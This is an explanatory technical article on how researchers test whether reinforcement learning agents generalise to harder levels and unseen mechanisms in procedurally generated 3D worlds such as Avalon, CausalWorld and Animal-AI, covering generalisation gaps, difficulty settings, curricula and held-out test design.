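# Generalisation of learned agents to held-out difficulty levels and unseen mechanisms in procedurally generated 3D tasks

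## What does it mean for an agent to generalise to a harder level or an unseen mechanism?

An agent is a program that observes a world and chooses actions in it. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and in a learned agent this is usually a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number called the reward after each action, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode, which is one run of play from start to finish. An agent generalises if its policy also works in worlds it was not trained on.

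*Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark for this kind of generalisation, set in 3D island worlds. The agent sees a 96 × 96 pixel image in colour and depth from its own position. It also receives the positions of its head and hands, its remaining energy and the time left. It can move, grasp and jump. The reward at each step is essentially the change in energy: eating raises it, while a long fall or a predator's attack lowers it. The episode ends when the energy runs out, the food is gone or time is up. Every task uses this same reward and only the world differs, so if an agent does worse on a new level, a changed goal cannot be the reason.

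### Another chasm, a wider chasm, a log

Avalon's worlds are procedurally generated. *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* (Risi and Togelius, 2019) defines procedural content generation as making game content by algorithm. Games have used the technique since at least 1980, when *Rogue* built a new dungeon for every game. *Elite* (1984) fitted thousands of planets into a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory by rebuilding each star system from a random seed whenever the player arrived. A seed is a number that fixes all the generator's random choices, so the same seed and settings always give the same level. A level here means one generated world in which the agent plays one episode. Avalon's generators take a seed and a single difficulty setting between 0 and 1, and the code converts the difficulty setting into quantities such as the width of a gap.

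In Avalon's "jump" task, food lies on the far side of a chasm. A new seed generates a different island with a chasm about as hard to cross. A higher difficulty setting widens the chasm and narrows the stretch where a jump can succeed, so the agent has to jump further and find the right place to do it. In the "bridge" task, the agent has to pick up a log, lay it across the gap and walk over. This is a new mechanism, meaning a rule of the world or a kind of object interaction that the jumping levels did not require.

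Suppose an agent has trained only on jumping levels. On a new seed, it has to recognise a familiar situation in unfamiliar scenery. On a wider chasm, it has to jump farther and more precisely. On the log level, it has to do something that training never rewarded, and it may have had no way to learn that a log can serve as a floor. An agent can easily pass the first test and fail the other two.

Difficulty and mechanism are not always easy to separate. In Avalon's "open" task, the easiest doors swing open when the agent walks into them, while the hardest can have three locks, including a timed switch. An agent trained only on easy doors faces new mechanisms on the hardest ones, although the experimenter has only raised the difficulty setting. An agent can also train on a task without using its mechanism. On some easy bridge levels, the log already lies across the gap, so the agent can collect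 its food without moving a log. Whether a level counts as harder or as new therefore depends on what the generator put into the training levels, not on the name of the task.

### The formal statement

Researchers usually model a single level as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$, and its return is the expected sum of rewards over the episode. An agent in a 3D world sees only what is in front of it, so the process is partially observable and the policy must choose actions based on observations instead of the full state.

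Studying generalisation requires a way to describe many levels at once. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced one, motivated by websites whose visitors behave differently depending on their age, location and device. The site has to act well without being told which kind of visitor it has. The paper calls this hidden, unchanging parameter the context. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) made a version of this idea the common framework for research on generalisation. In that version, the context $c$ stays fixed for the whole episode and determines everything about the level except which actions exist.

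For the chasm worlds, $c$ can be a triple of seed, difficulty setting and mechanism. An experimenter chooses one set of contexts for training, $C_{\text{train}}$, and another for testing, $C_{\text{test}}$. Levels from the second set are "held-out" if training never touches them. An imagined experiment might look like this:

| Levels | Seeds | Difficulty | Mechanism | What the agent meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
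| Training | 1 to 1,000 | 0 to 0.5 | jump | narrow chasms |
| Test of new seeds | 1,001 to 1,100 | 0 to 0.5 | jump | other chasms, no wider |
| Test of new difficulty | 1,001 to 1,100 | 0.6 to 1 | jump | wider chasms |
| Test of a new mechanism | 1,001 to 1,100 | 0 to 0.5 | bridge | gaps that call for a log |

All three tests use new seeds. If the wide chasms reused training seeds, the agent might profit from knowing the islands.

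The expected return of a policy on a set of contexts $C$ is its average return over levels drawn from that set:

$$J(\pi, C) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c \mid C)}\left[\text{return of } \pi \text{ in level } c\right]$$

The generalisation gap is the difference between the two averages:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, an agent that reaches the food on 90% of training levels and 60% of held-out levels has a gap of 0.3.

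The generalisation gap can mislead. An agent that acts at random does equally badly on the training and test levels, so its gap is about zero. Kirk and colleagues also warn that when the two sets come from different distributions, the test levels may simply be easier or harder. This hardly matters when only the seeds are new, but it always matters in a test of difficulty, because the experimenter made the test levels harder on purpose and even a very good player may reach less food on them. Part of the gap then comes from the levels and part from the agent. Kirk and colleagues advise looking first at performance on the held-out levels and using the gap as a supplement, for instance to choose between two agents with nearly equal test scores.

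*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) still uses this formalism. It defines one distribution of contexts for training and another for evaluation, and the contexts change physical properties such as gravity and friction. The agent never sees the context and has to act on its observations alone.

Once the contexts have a structure, one can say where a test lies relative to training. Testing between the difficulty settings used in training is interpolation, and testing beyond them is extrapolation. A test can also combine things that the agent met only separately in training. In Kirk and colleagues' example, an agent trains either with friction between 0.5 and 1 and gravity fixed at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 and friction fixed at 1. If a test then sets both to 0.5, the agent has seen each value before but never the two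 together. Similarly, a compositional test in the chasm worlds uses a level that requires both a jump and a log, after training on each separately. An experimenter cannot design these tests if the generator accepts only a seed, because they can then vary little besides the number of training levels. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend generators that also expose their settings.

Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered quantity, such as width, to be easiest. New combinations of familiar categories come next, then extrapolation along an ordered quantity, and last a category absent from training, such as an unseen mechanism. This ranking rests on reasoning rather than measurement. Training pushes the policy towards whatever earns reward in $C_{\text{train}}$, so if logs never mattered there, training does not determine what the policy does with one. Kirk and colleagues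 conclude that standard reinforcement learning gives no reason to expect correct behaviour on entirely unseen values. If an agent does use the log correctly, something else must explain it, such as knowledge from related worlds, a network design that suits the problem, or working out the solution on the spot.

### Zero-shot tests and adaptation

Tests of generalisation differ in how much experience of a new level an agent may have before its score counts. In a zero-shot test, the agent gets no training or practice on the held-out levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) tested agents this way in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, using CoinRun, a 2D platform game they made. An earlier benchmark based on the game *Sonic the Hedgehog* had let agents fine-tune for up to a million time steps at test time. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018)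 also distinguishes methods that keep the policy fixed at test time from methods that update it. Methods that update it are mostly called transfer learning, multi-task learning or meta-learning.

Adaptation is improvement on a new level through experience of it. It can happen through further training, over repeated attempts, or within a single episode. Adaptation within an episode is compatible with a zero-shot test. In Avalon, for example, an agent that tries to jump a chasm and falls short can climb out and try again at a narrower place. A policy that keeps a memory of the episode can change its behaviour in this way without any change to its network. Kirk and colleagues explicitly allow such agents. Their definition measures the return within one episode and does not limit what the agent learns during it, so it rules out only learning that carries over between test episodes.

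Being able to learn by trying things during an episode matters more for unseen mechanisms than for harder levels. An agent that has never handled a log is unlikely to know that it will bear weight, but it could find out by trying, within the limits of the episode's length. Avalon's evaluation gives both agents and humans five minutes on a bridge level. A zero-shot failure on an unseen mechanism may therefore mean that the agent could not discover the rule, or only that it did not have enough time to.

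There are still practical reasons to require zero-shot tests. Kirk and colleagues point out that many reinforcement learning agents learn too slowly or too dangerously to be trained after deployment. A policy that keeps changing would also need a new safety audit each time.

### Why a training score is not enough

The training score is an average over $C_{\text{train}}$, so two policies that do equally well on those levels get the same score, whatever they would do elsewhere. For example, two policies might both collect the food on all ten chasm levels in a training set. One recognises each island by its skyline and replays a route that once worked there, such as forty steps forward, a quarter turn and a jump. The other looks for the narrowest part of the chasm and jumps there. On an eleventh island, the first policy has no route to replay, but the second can still look for the narrowest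 part.

Memorising policies of this sort occur in practice. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe Brute, a program that searches for a good sequence of button presses without looking at the screen. In results from 2015 it beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. Their own experiments used 2D mazes, which they could fully control, but the results show that agents can memorise levels, and in principle this applies to 3D worlds too. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes. The best agents in every group reached the optimal training reward, yet their scores on unseen mazes differed widely, and agents trained on only ten mazes always did badly. Zhang and colleagues then flipped the sign of each object's reward at random, separately in each training maze, which left no rule to learn. Agents with small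 training sets still came close to the maximum reward, which they could only have done by remembering the mazes.

The same thing happens in 3D navigation. Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, trained agents in first-person mazes. Agents trained on one maze with a fixed goal took close to the shortest path. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes and tested on 100 unseen ones showed no sign of using what they had learned about a maze to return to a goal they had already found. They showed no sign of it on ten of their training mazes either, so the problem was not only a gap between training and test. The near-shortest paths in the fixed maze came from knowledge of that maze rather than a general navigation skill.

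*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) reports a similar contrast for agents that have no camera and know only their position and heading. An agent trained in a single building with fixed coordinates learned the shortest paths, with a path efficiency of about 99%. Agents with the same architecture that had to navigate unknown buildings learned to follow walls, which is less efficient but still works in an unfamiliar building.

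An agent with a higher training score can generalise worse. *Control of Memory, Active Perception, and Action in Minecraft* (Oh, Chockalingam and colleagues, 2016) tested agents in a corridor where a coloured block near the start indicates which of two goals at the far end gives the reward. The training corridors were 5, 7 and 9 blocks long. At length 9, a standard network of the time chose correctly in 99.0% of episodes, and a network with an added memory in 98.0%. At length 15, the standard network fell to 50.7%, about chance, while the memory network scored 96.7%. The standard network received only the last 12 frames, which in a long corridor no longer included the coloured block when the agent had to choose. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, since the memory network could use a larger memory at test time than in training. Even so, nobody could have predicted the standard network's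 drop from the training scores.

Testing on held-out seeds is enough to detect memorised levels, but it is less reliable for detecting shortcuts, which are behaviours that exploit some regularity of the training levels. New levels from the same generator with the same settings will often share that regularity.

Researchers were slow to adopt separate training and test environments. The Atari games that became the field's standard test have fixed levels and very little randomness, as Risi and Togelius note, so an agent could learn the particular sequence of events along with the game. Whiteson and colleagues proposed training and testing on separate samples of environments in 2011, but in 2018 Cobbe and colleagues still described using the same environments for both as customary. CoinRun and the mazes of Zhang and colleagues replaced fixed levels with generated ones and held back some seeds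 for testing. By 2021 Kirk and colleagues had listed 55 environments suited to tests of generalisation, several of them in 3D, and Avalon followed a year later. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) now treats generated levels as a proven way to train agents that generalise over a smooth range of levels. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies the finer distinctions outside 3D worlds, testing text-based agents separately on new instances, unseen families of mechanisms and longer tasks. In *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) write that agents acting in physical or simulated spaces still struggle in new environments, even ones that share their underlying structure with the training settings.

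## How is difficulty set, and how is part of its range kept for testing?

To train an agent on narrow chasms and test it on wide ones, an experimenter needs a generator that can control chasm width. In Avalon, each task has its own function that turns a single number, the difficulty setting, into a level. An experimenter can hold out part of the range for testing, say everything above 0.6, but what the test measures depends on how the function uses the number and on which levels the agent played in training.

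### From one number to a level

In Avalon's "climb" task, the food is at the top of a cliff. At difficulty 0.0, the cliff is low and the climbable strip is wide. At 1.0, the cliff is taller and the strip is narrower, with several angled segments, so the agent can't climb straight up. In the "stack" task, the food is on a high ledge. At 0.0, the blocks are already in place and the agent only has to jump onto them. At 1.0, it first has to build a pyramid, which Albrecht and colleagues describe as three blocks high in one passage and four layers high in another. In the "avoid" task, a higher difficulty adds predators and makes aggressive species more likely. In the "move" task, it makes the path to the food longer and narrower, until the agent is walking along thin strips across a chasm.

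The benchmark uses only a small part of what the generator can vary. The code has 34 settings for terrain shape, 43 for vegetation zones and 20 for the appearance of buildings. Albrecht and colleagues mainly varied the height and layout of the terrain and left most other variation switched off, including the colours of trees and animals.

The conversion from difficulty to quantities also involves chance. *Extending Avalon*, the developers' tutorial, shows this with a new task in which the agent has to knock an apple off a plinth with a stick. In *Extending Avalon*, the seed decides where the plinth stands. A higher difficulty setting makes it more likely that the stick lies far from the plinth and that the agent starts far from the stick. The generator draws the height $h$ of the plinth from a normal distribution whose centre depends on the difficulty $d$:

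$$h \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu(d),\ 0.2^2\right)$$

The centre $\mu(d)$ rises from just beyond the agent's reach to a maximum of 7.9 metres, which the developers found by trial.

Two levels with the same setting can therefore have plinths of different heights, and the ranges of heights at neighbouring settings overlap. Suppose $\mu$ rises by 0.3 metres between settings 0.5 and 0.6. A level made at 0.5 would then have a higher plinth than a level made at 0.6 about one time in seven. Training an agent on settings up to 0.5 and testing it just above would partly test heights it has practised. Leaving a gap between the training and test settings helps, as does sorting the levels by their actual plinth height.

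Task designers set the ends of the difficulty scale by judgement. The tutorial's rule of thumb is that random actions should sometimes succeed at 0, while a player should need significant effort at 1. This orders the levels within a task but doesn't define a unit, so 0.8 can't be read as twice as hard as 0.4, and 0.8 in "climb" need not be as hard as 0.8 in "jump". If an agent copes with levels 0.2 beyond its training range in one task but not in another, the increase in difficulty may simply have been smaller in the first.

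Newer 3D platforms also combine parameters to set difficulty. In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a language-model agent writes the code for worlds in Unreal Engine 5. The platform's navigation tasks have eight difficulty levels, each combining a path length with an obstacle density.

### Does a higher setting make a harder level?

A designer can be wrong about what agents find hard, so the order of the difficulty settings needs checking. A 2026 benchmark of 37 two-dimensional grid puzzles shows one way to do this, which would work equally well for 3D tasks. Each puzzle has four presets, from easy to expert, which change several things together, such as grid size, the number of objects and the number of steps. The developers ran four agents on every puzzle at every preset, with 25 seeds each. PPO in the table is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the other three agents are language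 models that read the grid as text.

| Agent | Training on the puzzles | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | a separate network for each puzzle and preset | 60.6% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | none | 49.4% | 33.2% | 22.3% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | none | 44.5% | 25.9% | 11.0% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 250,000 single steps from scripted solutions | 64.7% | 46.7% | 36.9% | 30.3% |

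Every agent's average success falls with each harder preset, so the presets are in the intended order overall. The relative drop between easy and expert ranges from 53% for the fine-tuned model to 83% for PPO.

These drops don't show a failure to generalise. The PPO networks scored 10.4% on expert levels after training on them for two million steps per puzzle, while GPT-5 mini and the original Qwen model had not trained on the puzzles at any preset. PPO's result is useful mainly as a reference point. If an agent trained only on easy levels solved 10% of the expert ones, it would roughly match PPO, which trained on expert levels directly.

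Some puzzles do not follow the averages. The developers had complete PPO learning curves at all four presets for 21 puzzles, and the presets were in the intended order of difficulty on 17 of them. On the other four, at least one preset was easier than the one below it. Anyone who holds out the hardest preset of a single task should therefore check the order for that task.

### Building the test set

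Avalon's test set has 50 worlds for each of its 20 tasks, 1,000 in total, and each world has its own seed. For each task, Albrecht and colleagues set 20% of the worlds to difficulty 1.0 and spread the rest evenly between 0 and 1. The "eat", "hunt" and "avoid" tasks differ slightly because the test set had to include every kind of food, prey and predator. The worlds added for this purpose have difficulty 0.5 in "eat" and 1.0 in the other two.

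This set covers the whole difficulty range, so it tests agents on new seeds but not on held-out difficulties. An experimenter can use it to test held-out difficulties by training only up to 0.6 and scoring the harder worlds separately. In a typical task, about 26 of the 50 worlds are above 0.6, including the ten at 1.0 and roughly 16 of the evenly spread ones. Human scores are available for all of them.

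Holding out the difficulty setting as a whole doesn't show why an agent fails. In "jump", the setting controls both the width of the chasm and the stretch where a jump can succeed, so an agent that fails at 0.8 may be jumping too short or choosing the wrong place. To find out which, the experimenter has to bypass the setting and change one quantity while keeping the other fixed, which Avalon's code allows. In the scheme of Kirk and colleagues, the experimenter chooses a training range for each quantity and then tests inside or outside it. The test gets harder as more quantities lie outside their ranges.

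A single difficulty number also restricts what the agent can learn in training. If chasm width and the length of the jumpable stretch both follow the difficulty setting closely, the agent sees narrow chasms it can cross almost anywhere and wide chasms it can cross in few places, but never a wide chasm with a long jumpable stretch. Kirk and colleagues argue that a policy trained on such linked quantities cannot learn that they vary independently, which makes every kind of generalisation harder. Varying width and stretch length separately would show the agent more combinations without making any level harder. Kirk and colleagues also expect training on a wider range of values to help with values outside that range. For example, an agent trained with several different counts of an object should handle a new count better than an agent trained with only one.

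The next choice is whether to test between the trained values or beyond them. A test of interpolation needs two separate training ranges, such as 0 to 0.3 and 0.6 to 1, with the test levels in the gap. For extrapolation, the agent might train from 0 to 0.6 and be tested above that range. If an agent solves levels at 0.7 but fails at 0.45, difficulty alone is an unlikely explanation, because it can solve harder levels. If it trained up to 0.6 and fails at 0.8, it may have failed to generalise, or the level may have been too hard for it even with practice. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter can train a second agent on the full range and compare the two on the same hard levels. Some benchmarks include both kinds of test, such as a suite of memory tasks that holds out a medium size and an extra-large one.

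Time limits can distort either test. A longer path takes more steps even for a perfect player, so with a short fixed limit an agent may fail hard levels only because it runs out of time. For scoring, Albrecht and colleagues gave agents and humans the same limits. Most tasks allow 5 minutes. Five longer ones, including "stack" and "explore", allow 10, and "navigate" and "find", in which a series of obstacles stands between the agent and a single fruit, allow 15. These limits do not change with difficulty, so they have to be long enough for the hardest levels. For training, Albrecht and colleagues tuned the limit for each task and difficulty so that 98% of human attempts would fit. Shorter limits save computation because an agent that cannot do the task stops sooner.

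The difference between the two sets of limits may matter because an Avalon agent receives the number of remaining frames as an input. The simulation runs at 10 steps per second, so a five-minute test starts with the counter at 3,000. An agent trained with shorter limits has never seen a value that high, so the test changes more than the difficulty. An experimenter could avoid this by using the test limits in some training episodes or by removing the counter from the input. Some of the 2D puzzles described above have the opposite problem, because their harder presets also tighten the step budget. Agents then have to solve a larger puzzle and do so more efficiently, and the success rate does not show whether they failed because of the puzzle's size or the tighter budget.

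### Can anyone solve the hard levels?

Every agent fails an impossible test level, and the failure looks like poor generalisation. In training, an impossible level only wastes time. The risk of generating one is greatest at the hard end of the difficulty range, where gaps are wide and paths are narrow, and tests of extrapolation use this end.

Some checks can run while the generator builds the level. *Extending Avalon* tells designers to make the code raise an error when it produces an impossible world, but they have to foresee what could go wrong. *SimWorld Studio* places the start and the goal on connected parts of a navigation mesh, a map of the surfaces an agent can walk on, so a route always exists. This works because the agent only has to walk. A connectivity check would wrongly reject a bridge level in Avalon, where no walkable route exists until the agent has moved the log.

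Albrecht and colleagues had people play the levels. Thirty-two participants recorded about 215 hours of play in virtual reality, and at least five different people played each test world. This cost about $12,000 in headsets, payments and prizes. Problems came up with 30 of the 1,000 worlds:

| What happened | Worlds | Replaced? |
|---|---|---|
| Software bugs, since fixed | 4 | yes |
| Nobody succeeded at first, but someone did after more attempts | 20 | no |
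| Nobody succeeded even after more attempts | 6 | yes |

Only one of the six worlds that nobody solved was impossible, because its terrain was so jagged that the fruit had landed out of the player's reach. Albrecht and colleagues judged the other five to be very difficult but solvable. If the solvability test had ended with five players, 25 solvable worlds would have counted as impossible. On nine of the 20 worlds that somebody eventually solved, the successful player needed several attempts. Albrecht and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of carrying out the moves, since the solutions did not require knowing the level in advance.

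The worlds that the first players failed to complete provide some evidence that the upper end of the difficulty scale is harder, at least for people. All those that Albrecht and colleagues list have settings of 0.74 or higher, and most are at 1.0. Replacing the five very difficult worlds made the test set slightly easier than the generator's true output at those settings. The effect on an average over 1,000 worlds is tiny, but it could matter more for "find", which has only 50 worlds and contained three of the five.

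### Harder levels that are also new

A difficulty test assumes that hard levels contain more of what the agent has already encountered. In Avalon this is true for only some tasks, because the generators also use the difficulty setting to decide which objects and animals appear.

| Task | What grows with difficulty | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| jump | width of the chasm | nothing new, only a shorter stretch where a jump succeeds |
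| open | number of locks, up to three | doors that slide or need pulling, sliding bolts, rotating bolts, timed switches |
| eat | complexity of opening the fruit | avocados need a blow from a rock, coconuts a fall from a height |
| throw | distance to the prey | birds that fly away replace frogs that hop slowly |
| descend | height of the cliff | a platform halfway down, which makes easy levels safer, disappears |
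| stack | height of the ledge | the agent has to move the blocks, which at 0.0 are already in place |

If an agent trained on easy doors fails at the locks in "open", the failure is weak evidence about whether it can handle more of a familiar obstacle. The hardest "descend" levels remove an easy solution that may have earned the agent much of its reward. Raising the difficulty setting is a cleaner test in "jump", where the agent needs the same skill at every level.

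The new elements become more frequent as the setting rises, with no fixed threshold, which makes the problem harder to spot. In "open", these elements are complicated doors and locks. A training range that ends at 0.5 might include a few timed switches, enough for one agent to learn them but too few for another. The experimenter can't tell from the setting alone whether a timed switch is new to the agent, and so has to count what the generated training levels contained. This is feasible in Avalon because the simulator can log the true state of every object. The experimenter can then separate test levels whose parts all occurred in training from those with something new, since only the first group tests difficulty.

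### Levels the agent never reaches

An agent may never train on the hardest levels, even when the training range nominally runs from 0 to 1. Albrecht and colleagues found that agents trained on worlds sampled uniformly from the full range learned nothing, because an untrained agent almost never reaches food on a hard level. They therefore used a curriculum, which changes the training levels as the agent improves.

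The rule is short. For each task, the program keeps a maximum difficulty $d_t$, which starts at 0. It draws each new level uniformly between 0 and $d_t$. If the agent eats all the food in time, $d_t$ goes up by a small step $H_t$, and otherwise it goes down by the same step. If $p$ is the agent's success rate on levels between 0 and $d_t$, the expected change after one level is

$$H_t\,p - H_t\,(1 - p) = H_t\,(2p - 1)$$

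The maximum difficulty rises only while the agent succeeds on more than half of its levels.

A hypothetical agent that solves every level up to difficulty 0.3 and none above would succeed half the time when the maximum training difficulty is 0.6, because half of its levels would be below 0.3. The maximum would therefore stay around 0.6, and the agent would see nothing harder, even though the nominal training range is 0 to 1. On a typical Avalon task, about 26 of the 50 test worlds would then be harder than anything it trained on. Its average score would measure both generalisation to new seeds and extrapolation to harder levels, although nobody meant to hold out any difficulty setting. The balance between the two also differs between tasks. In "throw", none of the published agents scored, so the maximum is very unlikely to have risen far above 0, and nearly the whole test was beyond the training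 range.

Albrecht and colleagues tuned the step size $H_t$ separately for each algorithm, to 0.005 for IMPALA, 0.0006 for DreamerV2 and 0.0003 for PPO. To move the maximum difficulty from 0 to 1, IMPALA needs at least 200 more successes than failures on a task, while PPO needs more than 3,300. Each process that generates levels keeps its own count. So two agents can follow the same protocol for the same number of steps but train on different ranges of difficulty. The one that does better on hard test levels may generalise better, or it may just have practised on harder levels.

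The curriculum in *SimWorld Studio* has a similar effect. It raises the difficulty only when the agent's average success on a batch passes a threshold set for that level, and it never lowers it, so the highest level reached is easy to identify. In Avalon, the maximum difficulty can fall again, so an agent may end its training on easier levels than it saw halfway through.

The released Avalon package has a setting for the initial difficulty, which Albrecht and colleagues set to 1, the top of the range, in their example code. Starting there does not solve the problem, because an untrained agent would mostly fail and, under the rule above, the maximum would come down again.

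A more reliable approach is to record the maximum difficulty for each task throughout training and report it next to the test scores. To test extrapolation deliberately, the experimenter must also cap the curriculum below the held-out range and check that the agent reached the cap. If the cap is 0.5 but the agent never got past 0.3, a test at 0.4 that was meant to vary only the seeds also exceeds the difficulty the agent trained on.

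## How can a mechanism be kept out of training?

An experimenter can hold out wide chasms by capping the difficulty setting during training. Most mechanisms have no such setting, so an experimenter who wants to hold out the log in Avalon's "bridge" task has to keep movable logs out of every training level and then decide what else counts as the same mechanism. An agent that has never moved a log may still have pushed blocks together in the "stack" task and climbed on them.

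### Four grades of novelty

The meaning of a success depends on how much the test differs from training. The examples below involve an imagined agent that has learned to cross gaps by laying a brown log over them.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Appearance | The log is blue and the ground is white. |
| Physical parameters | The log is twice as heavy. |
| Combination | The log lies behind a locked door. Training had logs and locked doors, but never in one level. |
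| Rule | There is no log. A button on the near side raises a bridge. |

Crossing with the blue log shows that the agent's policy doesn't depend on the colour brown, but it shows nothing new about bridges, because the old movements still work. Failure is more informative, since it means the agent relied on something irrelevant to the task. *EBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated robots that handle objects, includes a test of this kind. It replaces textures and lighting with unseen ones, leaves the physics unchanged, and draws the training and test textures from separate pools.

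An agent that succeeds with the heavier log may have noticed the weight and pushed harder, or it may always push as hard as it can. To find out which, the experimenter has to check whether the agent's behaviour changes with the weight.

Success on a new combination shows that the agent can use its skills in a sequence it never practised. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026) includes compositional tests of this kind. However, an agent may pass without a plan if it has separate habits of opening any door it sees and picking up any log it sees. The test is harder when the mechanisms interfere with each other, for example when the door swings shut unless the log props it open.

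An agent that presses the button and crosses the raised bridge has used a rule it never encountered in training. This would be the strongest result of the four, but one success could be an accident, because a wandering agent will sometimes bump into a button. *Schema* (2026) describes MazeBench, a 3D puzzle world whose layout helps with this problem. Its 256 connected rooms contain pushable blocks, lifts, bridges and ice. The player has to discover how each works and then reuse it in distant rooms, so a player who gets past one lift by luck will probably not get past the next five.

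If an agent has trained with buttons that open doors, a button that raises a bridge is closer to a new combination than to a new rule.

### Held-out physics in CausalWorld

Physical parameters are the easiest of the four to hold out, because they are numbers. Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *CausalWorld*, built a benchmark on this idea. A simulated robot with three fingers has to move blocks into a target shape, and its score is the share of the target that the blocks fill. For each variable, the benchmark has a range A, meant for training, and a separate range B, meant for testing. These are some of them, in the simulator's units:

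| Variable | Range A | Range B |
|---|---|---|
| Downward gravity | 7 to 10 | 4 to 7 |
| Floor friction | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Block mass | 0.015 to 0.045 | 0.045 to 0.1 |
| Block edge length | 0.055 to 0.075 | 0.075 to 0.095 |
| Each colour channel of the floor | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |

If $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the two ranges for variable $i$, the experimenter can train on $A_1 \times A_2 \times \dots \times A_n$ and test on

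$$A_1 \times \dots \times A_{i-1} \times B_i \times A_{i+1} \times \dots \times A_n$$

Only variable $i$ then leaves its training range, so that variable is the likely cause of any drop in the score. A and B touch, so a block of mass 0.046 counts as held-out although it is barely outside the training range. For the variables in the table, B also lies on only one side of A, so no test has stronger gravity than training did.

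Ahmed and colleagues trained 180 agents, using three reinforcement learning algorithms on four tasks. Some agents trained on a single unchanging set-up, some on targets that moved between episodes, and some with all the variables changing at once within range A. None of the agents learned to stack two blocks, so the researchers could not test whether that skill generalised.

In the block-pushing task, agents trained on the unchanging set-up could also push the block from new starting positions, but not to new targets. Ahmed and colleagues explain that an untrained agent knocks the block all over the floor as it explores, so it practises from many positions, while the target never moves. Both tests used positions outside the generator's training settings, but only the new targets were new to the agent. An agent can also trigger a supposedly held-out mechanism by accident during training, so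 experimenters should check the recorded episodes as well as the settings.

The agents trained with everything changing at once learned almost nothing, in some cases even after 100 million steps. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that they needed more training, or that no single strategy works for every combination of values, since the agents could not see the values that had changed. The networks also had no memory, so an agent could not estimate a block's weight from an earlier push.

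### Hidden tests from animal cognition

Most mechanisms can't be split into two ranges. For these, the most fully developed test comes from animal psychology, where an experimenter places food so that an animal can get it only by using a particular ability. Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Animal-AI Environment* that psychologists usually want to see what an animal does the first time it meets a type of maze. They would regard training on similar mazes as a flaw in the experiment, whereas it was standard practice in reinforcement learning.

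Animal-AI is a 3D environment set in a fenced arena of 40 by 40 units. The agent is a sphere one unit wide that can move forwards and backwards and turn, but can't jump or grasp. Its inputs are images from one camera and its own speed. There are seven classes of object: ramps, walls, cylinders, pushable boxes, pushable U- and L-shaped blocks, coloured spheres, and coloured zones on the floor. Green and yellow spheres are food, and red spheres and zones end the episode with a penalty. The experimenter can turn off the lights, which makes the camera image black.

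*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest held in this arena in 2019. Sixty teams had four months to train an agent. They had the arena and all the objects, and could build any training levels they liked. The 300 test tasks, each with three variants, were divided into 12 categories and kept secret. According to GoodAI's *Animal AI Olympics results*, the teams knew the categories' names, had brief descriptions of them, and could see their agent's score in each.

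The organisers hid the arrangements of objects but made the objects public. In one task, food lies inside a red zone and the agent has to drag it out with a U-shaped block. This rule was new to an agent that had never moved such a block, but less so to one whose team had guessed that dragging would matter. The winner, Denys Makoviichuk, repeatedly built training levels, watched what the agent did and adjusted the training. He also added a small reward for upward movement, which made the agent seek out ramps. The agent did not have to discover that ramps were useful, because a person had already worked that out.

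The table gives the percentage of tests passed in seven of the categories. The baseline is a short hand-written program that steers towards the colours of food and away from the colours of penalties. The other columns cover the entrants that beat it overall.

| Category | What the agent has to do | Baseline | Average entrant | Best entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-mazes | choose between two visible options | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
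| Weak generalisation | solve earlier tasks with new colours or odd features, such as a roof | 26.7 | 35.0 | 54.4 |
| Numerosity | choose the larger amount of food | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Support and gravity | get food that falls or rests on something | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
| Detours | move away from food to get around a barrier | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Object permanence | find food that has gone out of sight | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
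| Tool use | move an object to get at the food | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |

The entrants did well when they could see the food and approach it, but almost all of them failed when they had to move something first. A low score in a category does not necessarily mean that the agents lacked the ability it was named for. In "support and gravity", for example, the average entrant did worse than the baseline, but Crosby and colleagues found that many agents ignored food in the upper half of their view, probably because food had mostly been on the ground in training.

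Some agents also failed at the mildest kind of novelty. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) examined 30 of the entrants and found that they did much worse at fetching food when the walls, floor and ceiling had unusual colours. If an unfamiliar colour is enough to make an agent fail, its failure on a level with a new rule is weak evidence that the rule was the cause.

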